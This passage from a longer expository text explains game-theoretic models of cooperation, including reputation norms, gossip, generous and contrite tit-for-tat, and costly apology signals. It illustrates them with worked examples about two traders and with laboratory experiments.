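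In a second analysis, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, covered all eight norms but tested them only against unconditional helpers and defectors. The results depend mainly on how observers judge someone who helps a bad recipient:

| Norms | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Cooperation among followers | Who can invade |
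|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, including simple standing | Good | Good or bad | Close to the maximum if observers rarely err | Unconditional helpers, unless b/c is low |
| Two, including the one that spread in the simulations | Bad | Good | About 80% | Hardest to invade |
| Two, including stern judging | Bad | Bad | Half or less | Defectors |

If observers approve when a good donor helps a bad recipient, two observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree about the donor, as Ana and Ben did about Dora. In the middle row, disagreements spread until a donor with a bad mark helps someone, which earns approval whatever observers think of the recipient. Under stern judging, observers disapprove of any donor who helps a recipient they consider bad, so neither safeguard applies.

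The trade-off is that the norms in the top row favor unconditional helpers too much. Suppose donors always do what they intend and observers err at a small rate m. Under simple standing, someone who helps everybody looks bad to only a share m of observers. Followers of the norm look bad about twice as often on average, because they sometimes misjudge a good recipient, refuse to help, and lose the good opinion of nearly everyone. An unconditional helper thus receives about m × b more than a follower. The helper also spends about 2m × c more, because a follower refuses the roughly 2m of recipients who look bad to them. Helping everyone is therefore the better strategy when b exceeds 2c, as it does with b = 3 and c = 1.

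Simple standing can be stable in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's analysis, but it failed in the simulations. In the analysis, everyone sees every act, and an established norm only has to repel a few newcomers. In the simulations, some observers miss acts, and a norm must both repel newcomers and spread again after defectors have taken over. The simulations also set the benefit at five times the cost, well above the level at which unconditional helpers start to invade.

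### Approving of all help

Cooperation can survive an invasion by unconditional helpers. People who sanction bad players by refusing to help them can lose their own reputation, either under image scoring or because observers disagree about who deserved a refusal. Okada compared 256 norms under private assessment and found a way to resolve both dilemmas, in which observers are strict about how people treat good players and lenient about how they treat bad ones. In particular, helping a bad player should never lower a donor's reputation, so that people who wrongly lost theirs for a refusal can regain it by helping almost anyone.

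This leniency allows unconditional helpers to spread, but they can coexist stably with discriminators. With b = 3, c = 1 and error rates of 1%, enough discriminators remain to prevent defectors from spreading.

Okada also found stable cooperation under a norm that penalizes justified refusals but not selfish ones. Any act of help earns a good mark, refusing a good player leaves the donor's mark unchanged, and refusing a bad player earns a bad one. This norm needs a higher benefit relative to cost, and cooperation prevails from fewer starting points. But because cooperation can be stable even under this norm, stable cooperation is poor evidence that a reputation system is fair.

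### Scores and second looks

One remedy is to make each judgment matter less. Schmid and colleagues replace the two marks with a score from −5 to 5. An observer adds a point for each act the norm approves of, subtracts one for each act it condemns, and treats anyone with a score of 0 or more as good. If Ana has a score of 3 with Ben and he misunderstands one of her refusals, her score drops to 2 and he keeps helping her.

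Scores greatly improved the simulation results. For three norms, followers now made up more than 80% of the population on average, and for a fourth, almost 70%. Under the best three, cooperation stayed at around 85% even when observers misread 10% of acts. A population of followers also recovered faster from a single disagreement.

Simple standing and stern judging still failed. Both rate it as good when one bad player refuses another, so in a population of defectors, some earn good reputations by refusing each other. Schmid and colleagues call such norms gullible. All four successful norms rate these refusals as bad.

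The buffer that protects Ana also protects opportunists, because a player with the top score can refuse five good partners in a row and still count as good. Cooperation was therefore highest with an intermediate number of possible scores. The norm that had done well with two marks fell from 89% to 46% of the population when there were three possible scores.

Observers can also look at more than one of a person's acts. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) extend Berger's tolerant rule to stern judging. Under their rule, "look twice, forgive once", an observer calls a player bad only if the norm condemns both of two sampled acts. If Ben would approve of 96% of Ana's acts, the chance that he disapproves of two drawn at random, and so calls her bad, is 0.16%.

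With b/c = 5 and error rates of 2%, stern judging then becomes stable against unconditional helpers and defectors, and players intend to help in more than 99.8% of encounters. The second look helps only if observers forgive a single bad act. Observers who require both acts to be good do worse than those who look once, because they have more chances to see an isolated failure. More observations don't always help. When Michel-Mata and colleagues let the number of observations evolve without penalizing extra ones, populations generally settled on the smallest number available, starting from two. Observers who looked more often judged more accurately, but less careful players could exploit those observers' readiness to judge others as good.

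Looking twice has two further weaknesses. First, it cannot spread in a population of defectors, because an observer who uses it with stern judging regards about 62% of them as good and wastes help on them. Second, a player who ignores reputations and helps at random with a fixed probability can invade a population that uses only this rule, although a mixture of tolerant and stricter observers can sometimes keep such players out.

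### A shared assessor

Scores and second looks limit the damage from disagreement, but observers can also try to remove the disagreement itself. For example, Ben could judge Ana's refusal by her opinion of Carl instead of his own. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, call this empathetic assessment and accept that it can restore cooperation. But they point out that it takes mental effort and invites manipulation, since a donor who wants to avoid helping could pretend to think badly of every partner. Ben could not then tell Ana's sincere mistake from an opportunist's invented excuse.

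Radzvilavicius and colleagues study an alternative in which a board's members observe everyone and publicly announce a single verdict on each player. If everyone relies on the board, Ana and Ben cannot disagree about Carl. With b = 5, c = 1 and error rates of 2%, a board of two makes cooperation stable under stern judging, which private assessment never does. Larger boards usually add little.

The board must decide how many members have to approve before it calls someone good. Suppose each of two members independently misjudges 2% of acts. If both must approve, the board condemns about 4% of good acts and passes only 0.04% of bad ones. If one approval is enough, the two figures swap. Stern judging and simple standing support more cooperation with a strict board, which lets few wilful defectors through. Image scoring needs a lenient board because it condemns so many justified refusals.

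Radzvilavicius and colleagues show that people can come to follow such a board instead of their own judgment. In a population that uses stern judging privately, a strict board rates most people as bad. The first person to follow it therefore gains by helping hardly anyone while half the population still thinks well of that person. Others copy this behavior, and cooperation rises as opinions converge. Once everyone follows the board, anyone who returns to private judgment will sometimes refuse a player the board rates as good, and lose reputation for it.

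A shared opinion also makes false condemnations unanimous. A player whom the board wrongly condemns cannot get help from anyone until the next verdict, whereas under private assessment someone whom Ben misjudges can still get help from Ana. Somebody must also set up the board and pay for it. Radzvilavicius and colleagues leave its creation largely to political science, while *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) examines funding it through taxes.

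### Gossip, and why it must be honest

Gossip can produce agreement without a board. In Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, players form private opinions and then exchange them before observing again. They may repeatedly adopt the opinions of randomly chosen peers, or each may consult a single source with probability Q. The two methods have the same effect on agreement if

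τ = −ln(1 − Q²)

where τ is the number of rounds of peer gossip divided by the size of the population.

Cooperation under stern judging needs a minimum amount of gossip, which falls as the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c rises. In the model, with error rates of 2%, b = 3 and c = 1, players must consult the gossip source at least 43% of the time. In a population of 100, about 21 rounds of peer gossip between observations would have the same effect. If b is 1.5 times c, the minimum consultation rate rises to 63%. Gossip sustains cooperation by making opinions match, even though each listener may replace a correct opinion with a wrong one.

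Gossip can also be deliberately false. If observers excuse Ana's refusal whenever they think Carl is bad, an opportunist can refuse to help Carl for selfish reasons and make the refusal look justified by spreading a false story that he is a cheat. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* cites earlier work in which enough rounds of gossip made cooperation robust to honestly mistaken reports, but finds that strategic deception undermines cooperation.

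Players with no motive to lie may still have no incentive to tell the truth. In the basic model of *Tit for Tattling* (Odouard and Price, 2022), players meet a new partner each round and then give that partner a tag, 0 or 1, which the next player to meet that partner sees. The tag affects how others treat its recipient but has no direct effect on the player who gives it. Careless or false taggers therefore earn as much as honest ones, so honest tagging can gradually disappear, along with the cooperation that depends on it.

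Odouard and Price identify three conditions that keep both cooperation and honest reporting in place. The norm must reward the behaviour it prescribes, as stern judging does. Third parties must watch interactions and lower the reputations of people who give false tags or withhold them. Finally, players must occasionally defect by mistake, which exposes anyone who won't report defectors. If nobody ever defected, these players would look just like honest ones and could multiply unnoticed until real defectors arrived.

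The second condition is the hard one to meet, because a third party can judge whether a tag is false only after watching the exchange behind it. People need gossip in the first place because they cannot watch most of what others do.

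## Accidents in repeated games: generosity and contrition

Partners who deal with each other every week need little gossip, since each sees how the other behaves. Their cooperation can rest on *direct reciprocity*, in which each helps the other because the other can later return the help or withhold it. But a partner who receives no crates one week still has to guess why and decide whether to send any the next week.

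Suppose Ana grows fruit and Ben grows vegetables. Every week they play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each deciding whether to send the other a crate. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs with letters:

| Letter | Name | What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Temptation | I defect, my partner cooperates | 3 |
| R | Reward | We both cooperate | 2 |
| P | Punishment | We both defect | 0 |
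| S | Sucker's payoff | I cooperate, my partner defects | −1 |

### How one slip starts a feud

A player who uses tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The strategy became famous in the 1980s, when it won two tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised for computer programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the code of the 63 programs in the second tournament and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, although Knight and colleagues found that this set of opponents particularly favoured it. A program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. It behaves much like tit-for-tat but has extra rules for escaping mutual or alternating defection.

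Tit-for-tat has no such rules, and one accident is enough to show why they matter. In week 2, Ana's lorry breaks down:

| Week | Ana | Ben | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends | Sends | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Fails to send | Sends | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | Sends | Refuses | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | Refuses | Sends | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | Sends | Refuses | −1 | 3 |

Each refusal is a response to the one before, so the pattern continues until something else goes wrong. Ana and Ben now average 1 a week instead of 2. Another accident can make matters worse. If Ben's lorry breaks down in week 4, both will have defected that week, and both will go on refusing.

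The long-run outcome depends on the kind of error. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, consider errors that can turn either move into its opposite. Two tit-for-tat players then spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, and their average payoff is again 1. Broken lorries only turn cooperation into defection, so nothing restores cooperation, and Ana and Ben eventually stop trading, as an image-scoring population stops helping when help sometimes fails.

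People respond badly to strict reciprocity too. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar studied gaps between what a person intends and what the partner receives, such as an email that goes unanswered because a network is down. Such gaps lowered cooperation when the partner followed tit-for-tat, and the researchers recommend generosity.

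### Forgiving a share of defections

In *generous tit-for-tat*, a player always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and also cooperates after a fixed share of the partner's defections, chosen at random. If Ana and Ben both forgive two thirds of defections, Ben will probably send vegetables the week after Ana's breakdown, and the feud never starts. If he retaliates, Ana will probably forgive him. One slip leads to an average of 0.5 further refusals, compared with 2 if both forgive one third.

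Generosity has a ceiling, because a partner who expects forgiveness has less reason to cooperate. The share forgiven must stay below the smaller of two numbers:

1 − (T − R)/(R − S)  and  (R − P)/(T − P)

The first number comes from calculating whether a partner benefits from defecting once. Defecting gains the partner T − R this week, but if the generous player retaliates next week while the partner cooperates, the partner loses R − S. To deter this, the chance of retaliation must be large enough for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

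The second comes from a partner who considers defecting every week. This partner would receive T whenever the generous player forgives and P otherwise, and the average must be lower than the R from steady cooperation.

For Ana and Ben, the first number is 1 − (3 − 2)/(2 + 1) = 2/3 and the second is (2 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 2/3. Both always equal 1 − c/b in the donation game, but they can differ in other games. With Axelrod's payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, they are 1/3 and 1/2, so the ceiling is 1/3.

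If Ben forgives exactly two thirds of Ana's defections, her conduct makes no difference to her income. A theorem by Boerlijst and colleagues implies that any partner of a player who forgives this share averages 2 a week, whether the partner cooperates always, sometimes or never. If Ana never sends anything, she still receives a crate worth 3 in two weeks out of three. Ben sends those crates and gets nothing back, so he loses an average of two thirds of a point a week.

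Accidents lower the ceiling slightly, because some of the crates that a cooperative partner has earned never arrive. If one intended delivery in ten fails, the ceiling is about 63%. The table shows long-run results at that accident rate:

| Share forgiven | Weekly payoff with another generous player | A constant defector's weekly payoff | Weekly loss to a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
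| 1/10 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 1/3 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 1.64 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| 2/3 | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.60 |

The first small amount of forgiveness helps the most. Raising the share of defections forgiven from a half to two thirds adds only 0.07 to what two well-meaning partners earn, but it adds 0.45 to what a defector earns and makes constant defection the better choice.

Generous tit-for-tat doesn't distinguish accidents from opportunism. A player who forgives half of all defections forgives half of the missed deliveries caused by a broken lorry and half of those caused by a sale to a higher bidder. The strategy works because defection leaves the defector worse off on average, even though many individual defections are beneficial.

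Another drawback of generous tit-for-tat is that it forgives at random. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) point out in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that random forgiveness is unpopular in public policy. A predictable alternative is *tit-for-two-tats*, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. But a partner who defects every other week never triggers retaliation and averages 2.5, while the forgiving player averages 0.5.

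Another predictable rule is to retaliate once and then cooperate again, whatever the partner did in the meantime. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) tested this rule, called Forgiver, against 25 other simple strategies in a game where players take turns. With b = 3, c = 1 and errors in 5% of moves, two Forgivers earn about 175 each over 100 rounds, whereas two tit-for-tat players earn about 105. A constant defector earns 148 against a Forgiver, less than another Forgiver would, but the Forgiver loses 36. Of 10,000 random starting populations, 77% evolved into a cooperative mixture made up mostly of Forgivers. Only 33% did when b was twice c.

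### Accepting one retaliation

Ana knows that her lorry broke down, even if Ben doesn't. In *contrite tit-for-tat*, another of Sugden's proposals, she uses this knowledge to end the feud herself. The strategy applies standing to a single pair of players instead of a population of strangers.

As before, players lose good standing by defecting, unless the partner was in bad standing. Here that exception covers only a defector who was in good standing, and any cooperation restores good standing. Contrite players cooperate unless they are in good standing and their partner is in bad standing. After the breakdown, the game goes as follows:

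| Week | Ana | Ben | Ana's standing afterwards | Ben's standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends | Sends | Good | Good |
| 2 | Fails to send | Sends | Bad | Good |
| 3 | Sends | Refuses | Good | Good |
| 4 | Sends | Sends | Good | Good |

Week 3 looks the same as under tit-for-tat. In week 4, however, Ana doesn't retaliate for Ben's refusal, because he was entitled to it. The crate she gave without getting one back serves as an apology.

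Contrition also compensates Ben for the accident. Over weeks 2 and 3, Ana receives 3 and then −1, while Ben receives −1 and then 3, for a total of 2 each. Without the accident, each would have had 4. If Ben had forgiven her, Ana would have had 5 and Ben 1. The pair loses one more crate with contrition than with forgiveness, but they share the loss equally.

Under this rule, Ana's reason for defecting doesn't affect her standing, so she would also fall into bad standing if she had sold the fruit to someone else. She would gain 1 in the week of the sale and lose 3 in the week of the retaliation, so the sale would leave her worse off overall if the chance of another week is above one third. If she never makes amends, Ben keeps refusing, and she earns nothing from the second week on. If she alternates between cheating and making amends, Ben still suffers, because both then average 1 a week instead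 of 2.

Standing works better for brief accidents than for a season without fruit, when Ana cannot make amends, as was also the case among strangers. It also has no category for an override. If a court forbids a single delivery and Ana obeys, she must still accept retaliation even though she did the right thing.

### Pavlov, Remorse and contrition

Boerlijst and colleagues compare contrite tit-for-tat with several rivals. *Pavlov* players cooperate if both players made the same move in the previous round and defect otherwise. *Remorse* has the same rules of standing as contrite tit-for-tat, but players cooperate only when they are in bad standing or after a round in which both cooperated. In *Prudent Pavlov*, once cooperation breaks down, players resume it only after two rounds of mutual defection. The table shows how two players with the same strategy recover after Ana defects by mistake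 in week 2. Each cell gives Ana's move and then Ben's, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Strategy | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Pavlov | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| Remorse | D, C | C, D | D, D | C, C |
| Prudent Pavlov | D, C | D, D | D, D | C, C |

Pavlov restores cooperation as quickly as contrition does, but it never compensates Ben. Over weeks 2 and 3, Ana earns 3 and Ben loses 1. Pavlov players also do badly against a constant defector, because they try cooperating again after every round of mutual defection. On average, they lose half a point a week and the defector earns 1.5. Against the same opponent, a contrite player loses 1 in the first week and nothing after that.

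Boerlijst and colleagues report that contrite tit-for-tat can invade a population of defectors just as well as tit-for-tat can, while Pavlov and generous tit-for-tat can do so only after another strategy has made the population more cooperative.

Sugden showed that contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable when moves occasionally fail and the game might end after any round. The stability of Pavlov and Remorse depends on the payoffs. If w is the chance of another round, Pavlov is stable when T + wP is less than R + wR, and Remorse is stable when T + wP is greater. With Ana and Ben's payoffs, Pavlov is stable if w is above one half and Remorse is stable if w is below one half.

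Boerlijst and colleagues also simulated evolving populations in which one move in a thousand went wrong. They started 100 runs from a population of defectors at each of two levels of temptation, with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

| Strategy that took over, alone or with close variants | T = 5.5 | T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 79 | 71 |
| Remorse | 21 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 0 | 20 |
| Weakling | 0 | 9 |

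*Weakling* players cooperate only when in bad standing, so two of them alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Contrition did best at both levels, partly because more of its variants do about equally well. But players in these simulations always saw their partner's actions correctly.

### When both players think they are justified

Suppose instead that no lorry breaks down, but in week 2 the driver leaves Ben's vegetables at the wrong gate and Ana believes that he sent nothing. Ana and Ben are both contrite and follow the rules of standing exactly.

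| Week | Ana | Ben | What Ana believes | What Ben believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sends | Sends | Ben cheated | Both cooperated |
| 3 | Refuses | Sends | She retaliated and he made amends | Ana cheated |
| 4 | Sends | Refuses | Ben cheated again | He retaliated and she made amends |
| 5 | Refuses | Sends | She retaliated and he made amends | Ana cheated again |

Ana and Ben are back in the alternating feud, earning 1 a week. Neither feels a need to make amends, because each remembers all their own refusals as justified. Each even takes the other's ordinary deliveries as admissions of guilt. As with stern judging under private assessment, one disagreement about the past keeps leading to new ones.

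Remorse also fails to recover from this kind of error, but Pavlov and Prudent Pavlov recover. Pavlov players respond only to whether their moves matched, so they don't have to agree about who was at fault. After Ana's mistaken refusal in week 3, both refuse in week 4 and both cooperate in week 5. Generous tit-for-tat also copes with misread deliveries, since a player is as likely to forgive a defection that never happened as a real one.

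People often misread a partner's action when they have to infer it from its results. In *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) report that cooperation fell in a laboratory repeated prisoner's dilemma when they made payoffs vary at random, which can lead players to draw the wrong conclusion about what their partner did.

Contrition ends a feud only if the player who slipped is contrite. Suppose Ana is contrite but Ben uses plain tit-for-tat. If Ana slips, she accepts his retaliation and the feud ends. If Ben slips, Ana retaliates, he copies her refusal a week later, and she treats his copy as a new offence, so the feud continues. Generosity can end a feud that either player started.

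*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, simulations and theory. Pavlov was not robust, but generous tit-for-tat worked well against players who had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better once the other players had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation.

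Hilbe (2009), in *Contrition does not ensure cooperation*, showed that contrite tit-for-tat is not always evolutionarily stable, even when players see every move correctly. Defectors do better when accidents are relatively frequent and mutual cooperation brings little benefit. Hilbe also found that perception errors greatly reduce cooperation.

Yi and colleagues looked for a strategy that repairs accidents without any record of standing. They examined all 65,536 strategies that depend on both players' last two moves. A strategy had to restore cooperation with a copy of itself, take advantage of unconditional cooperators, and never let a partner exploit it repeatedly. Four strategies met these requirements, and only one also recovered when both players made a mistake at the same time.

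A player who follows this strategy normally uses tit-for-tat. After noticing their own mistake, they do the opposite of the partner's last move until both have cooperated again, or until the partner alone has defected twice in a row. If Ana slips, she and Ben both refuse the next week. The week after that, she sends a crate while he refuses, and then both cooperate. Ana takes responsibility for her own error and never has to judge Ben's, but each accident leads to three further refusals, compared with only one between contrite players.

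### What people do when moves go wrong

For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recruited 384 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to play a repeated donation game with accidents. After each round, a pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players knew this error rate and were told when the computer had changed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one. Each person played with a series of partners, never the same one twice.

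The table covers the last four partners, when players had gained some experience. *Leniency* is how often a player kept cooperating straight after the partner's first defection. *Forgiveness* is how often a player who had stopped cooperating with a defector went back to cooperating in the next round.

| b/c | Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | Below 30% | 15% |
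| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | None | 78% | 42% | 19% |

People were much more lenient when a defection could have been an accident. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. People were more lenient when the error rate was one in 16 than when it was one in eight, which surprised the researchers.

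Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which of 20 strategies best explained the choices in each treatment. When one move in eight was an error and b/c was at least 2, lenient strategies accounted for 60% to 63% of players. Most of these players apparently waited for a second or third defection before retaliating, rather than forgiving at random as in generous tit-for-tat. A repeated defection is better evidence of intent than a single one, because a partner who always means to cooperate but fails one time in eight will fail in both of two consecutive rounds only one time in 64. The researchers found no sign of Pavlov in any main treatment, even at b/c = 4, where it would have been an equilibrium.

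The researchers also calculated that, at b/c = 4, the lenient strategy tit-for-two-tats would earn 29.7 points per partner against the mix of strategies people used, compared with 21.0 for constant defection. Yet 23% of players in that treatment always defected. Some of them rarely cooperated, so they had little chance to discover that cooperating earned more. At b/c = 1.5, constant defection was the best strategy.

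Some players reported cooperating at first and then deliberately defecting, hoping that their partner would blame the computer. But players who cooperated once and then always defected made up an estimated 2% at most of any treatment. A subtler opportunist could have defected in the first round and played tit-for-two-tats afterwards. At b/c = 4, this would have earned only 0.2% more than playing tit-for-two-tats from the start, so players had little to gain from discovering it. Partners outside the laboratory may have more rounds to learn how much leniency they can exploit.

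In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a strategy missing from the original list. Under *Payback*, a player who defects alone must cooperate while the other defects, and then both return to cooperation. This is the same strategy as contrite tit-for-tat, since the two prescribe the same move after every possible history.

With Payback added, the estimated share of players using plain tit-for-tat dropped to zero in four of the six treatments. An estimated 7% to 15% of players used Payback in the treatments with errors, and 17% did in the treatment without them. Bigoni and colleagues had found it odd that anyone used tit-for-tat, because it is not an equilibrium in any of the treatments. Payback is an equilibrium in all six, but only narrowly at b/c = 1.5, where the chance of another round has to be at least 85% and was 87.5% in the experiment.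 If the games had been slightly shorter on average, contrition would have run into the problem that Hilbe described.

Payback also explains when cooperation rose sharply. A cooperative strategy is *risk dominant* if it is your better choice when you expect half of your partners to use it and half always to defect. Tit-for-tat becomes risk dominant only at b/c = 2.5, but Payback does so at b/c = 2. Cooperation rose most between b/c = 1.5 and 2, as expected if players use Payback.

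The case for widespread contrition is weaker than the case for leniency. When Bigoni and colleagues replaced tit-for-tat with Payback in a short list of strategies, the overall fit was about the same, so the data don't clearly distinguish the two. Even with Payback on the full list, lenient strategies remained more common in every treatment with errors where b/c was at least 2. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024), reviewing the wider literature, similarly conclude that models are good at predicting when people will cooperate but less good at predicting which strategies they will use in games with no fixed end.

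The experiment's conditions also favoured contrition. Players always knew when their own move had gone wrong, and both saw the same actual moves, so they could not start retaliating because one of them had misread a move. The computer caused every accident, so none could result from carelessness. Players couldn't offer explanations or see what their partner had intended. A later experiment, *Its the thought that counts*, examined how people use information about intentions.

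## Costly signals and apologies

When observers cannot see intentions, a defector can still show good faith by giving something up. The contrite player accepts one retaliation, but that requires meeting the same partner again. Among strangers, the next person to judge Ana has usually never dealt with her. If Ana throws away whatever she saved by not delivering, that person at least learns that she didn't keep it.

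### Giving up what a refusal saved

Tanaka, Ohtsuki and Ohtsubo (2016), in *The Price of Being Seen to Be Just*, turned this idea into a strategy called *intention signalling*. A donor who has withheld help, for whatever reason, may destroy a resource worth s. Players are in bad standing only if, the last time they were a donor, they withheld help and did not destroy the resource. Followers of the strategy try to help anyone in good standing and refuse anyone in bad standing, and they destroy the resource whenever they refuse or accidentally fail to help.

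Observers therefore need to know what a donor did but not whom the donor refused. Tanaka and colleagues consider this important because earlier experiments gave mixed evidence on whether people use second-order information at all. They also cite an experiment in which people who had refused to help a defector later became more generous, apparently to repair their reputations.

Tanaka and colleagues set the cost of the signal, s, equal to the cost of helping, c, so a player saves nothing by faking the signal instead of helping. If helping cost 1 and the signal only 0.4, a player who never helped could keep a good reputation for 0.4 a turn, while honest donors bore a cost of 1.

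The strategy must also do better than plain defection, without help or signals. Let ω be the chance of another round with anyone in the population, so that the game lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average. In each round a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient. Without accidents, a follower among followers pays c half the time and receives b half the time, for an expected total of

(b − c) / [2(1 − ω)]

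A defector starts in good standing and receives b every round until its first turn as donor, after which nobody helps it again. It is a recipient in the first round with probability 1/2. The chance that a second round takes place and the defector is a recipient in both is ω/4, and so on. These terms add up to 1/(2 − ω), so the defector expects b/(2 − ω). The follower earns more when

ω > 2c / (b + c)

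With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round, ω, must exceed one half, which means more than two rounds on average. At ω = 0.9, the follower's expected payoff is 10 and the defector's is about 2.7. If b is 2, the threshold rises to two thirds.

Unconditional helpers never signal, so they do worse after an accident. They save c but miss b each time they are a recipient before their next turn as donor, which happens ω/(2 − ω) times on average. Signalling is therefore worthwhile if bω/(2 − ω) exceeds c, which rearranges into the same condition as before. Frequent accidents raise the threshold slightly. With b = 3 and c = 1, ω must exceed 0.54 if one act of help in ten fails.

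### Who gives up money, and who trusts them

Tanaka and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments with 107 and 102 students at a Japanese university, excluding three from each. The students thought they were playing the donation game with five others, but a computer program made all the other choices. A donor received 5 yen and could keep it or give it up so that the recipient got 10 yen. The computer cancelled 10% of gifts and told the donor immediately.

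After 50 practice rounds, the students played 100 more in one of two conditions. In the signalling condition, donors who had not given could abandon their 5 yen, and later donors saw whether they had done so. In the standing condition, donors could not do this, but they saw how their recipient had acted towards an earlier partner and how that partner had acted before (second-order information).

In the first experiment, recipients never learned whether their donors had helped, so students could not pick up the strategy by watching others. Even so, 48 of the 52 students in the signalling condition abandoned money at least once:

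| Why the recipient got nothing | Students who abandoned money at least once |
|---|---|
| The computer cancelled the gift | 45 |
| The donor refused someone in bad standing | 31 |
| The donor refused someone in good standing | 22 |

Students signalled at the highest rate after accidents and the lowest after selfish refusals. The rate varied even more between students. The 13 who refused good recipients more than 80% of the time signalled after fewer than 1% of their defections. Another 19, who refused bad recipients more than 80% of the time but good ones less often, signalled after 34% of theirs.

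In the second experiment, recipients saw what each donor chose, and four of the five simulated players in the signalling condition used intention signalling themselves. Students signalled more often than in the first experiment, and about as often after deserved refusals as after accidents, but still less after selfish refusals. Only five students were consistently selfish, refusing good recipients at least half the time. They signalled after 48% of their defections, compared with 82% for the 18 who mainly refused bad recipients.

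The signal also changed how others behaved. In both experiments, donors helped recipients who had abandoned their money more often than those who had kept it, though in the first experiment they helped givers most often. Second-order information had less effect. In the first experiment's standing condition, students treated someone who had refused a defector no better than someone who had refused a giver. In the second experiment, they treated someone who had refused a defector somewhat better, but not as well as someone who had given.

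The first experiment is better evidence that people think of signalling on their own, because the simulated players in the second demonstrated it. Neither experiment shows that a group of real people would settle on the strategy together, and Tanaka and colleagues leave that test to future research. The stakes were also artificial, because the researchers paid every student 1,500 yen whether or not they abandoned money in the game, though the students may not have known this while they played.

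### What the sacrifice costs

In the second experiment, students in the signalling condition earned 388 yen in the game, compared with 440 in the standing condition. Some of that difference is money destroyed in signalling. Destroying it can still be worthwhile, because a player who signals after an accident keeps receiving help, whereas a player under the standing strategy stays in bad standing until there is a chance to make amends. With b = 3 and c = 1, players earn an average of 0.85 a round with signals and 0.82 with standing, assuming that everyone follows the same strategy, one act of help in ten fails and observers make no mistakes. Under the same assumptions but with b twice c, as in the experiments, they earn 0.40 with signals and 0.41 with standing.

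Deserved refusals are a harder problem because a self-interested donor has no reason to sanction anyone. A donor who meets a known cheat can give up 1 to help, or refuse and then destroy 1. Either way, the donor keeps a good name and loses 1. Tanaka and colleagues tested the strategy against unconditional helpers who never signal, and those helpers fall behind only after accidents. Players who tried to help everyone and signaled after their own accidents would earn as much as followers of the strategy. So would players who refused everyone and signaled every time. Either type could spread by chance.

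Changing the signal's cost would deter one of these strategies but encourage the other. If the signal costs more than helping, refusing everyone becomes a losing strategy, but sanctioning a cheat also costs more than helping one. If it costs less, both sanctioning cheats and refusing everyone become attractive. An observer who knew the recipient's record could waive the cost for deserved refusals, but the strategy was meant to work without that knowledge.

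In the donation game, the only gain from defecting is the saved cost c. A supplier who diverts a hundred crates to a higher bidder may gain much more. If the diversion brings in 2 more than delivering would have, the supplier can destroy 1, look sincere and still gain 1. To show sincerity, the sacrifice has to match the private gain, which observers often don't know.

Costly apologies also work less well when a supplier is unable to deliver. In the experiments, a donor whose gift failed always had 5 yen left to abandon, but a supplier who lost the crop to frost has saved nothing by not delivering. Asking that supplier to destroy money equal to the value of a hundred crates would test wealth as much as good faith, and a rich opportunist would pass more easily than an honest grower close to bankruptcy. Overrides raise a related problem, because a supplier under a season-long court order would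 have to pay for every delivery the court forbids, and would lose as much by obeying as by delivering.

Tanaka and colleagues point out that any act can serve as a signal if real defectors have no incentive to perform it, and that some such acts need not be wasteful. They mention a model by Ghang and Nowak in which players can refuse to interact with an uncooperative partner without harming their own reputations, and another by Roberts in which donors keep searching until they find a partner whose record satisfies them. Both make it easier to turn away a cheat, but they do little for a supplier who fails to deliver to a good customer because a lorry broke down.

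### Compensation instead of waste

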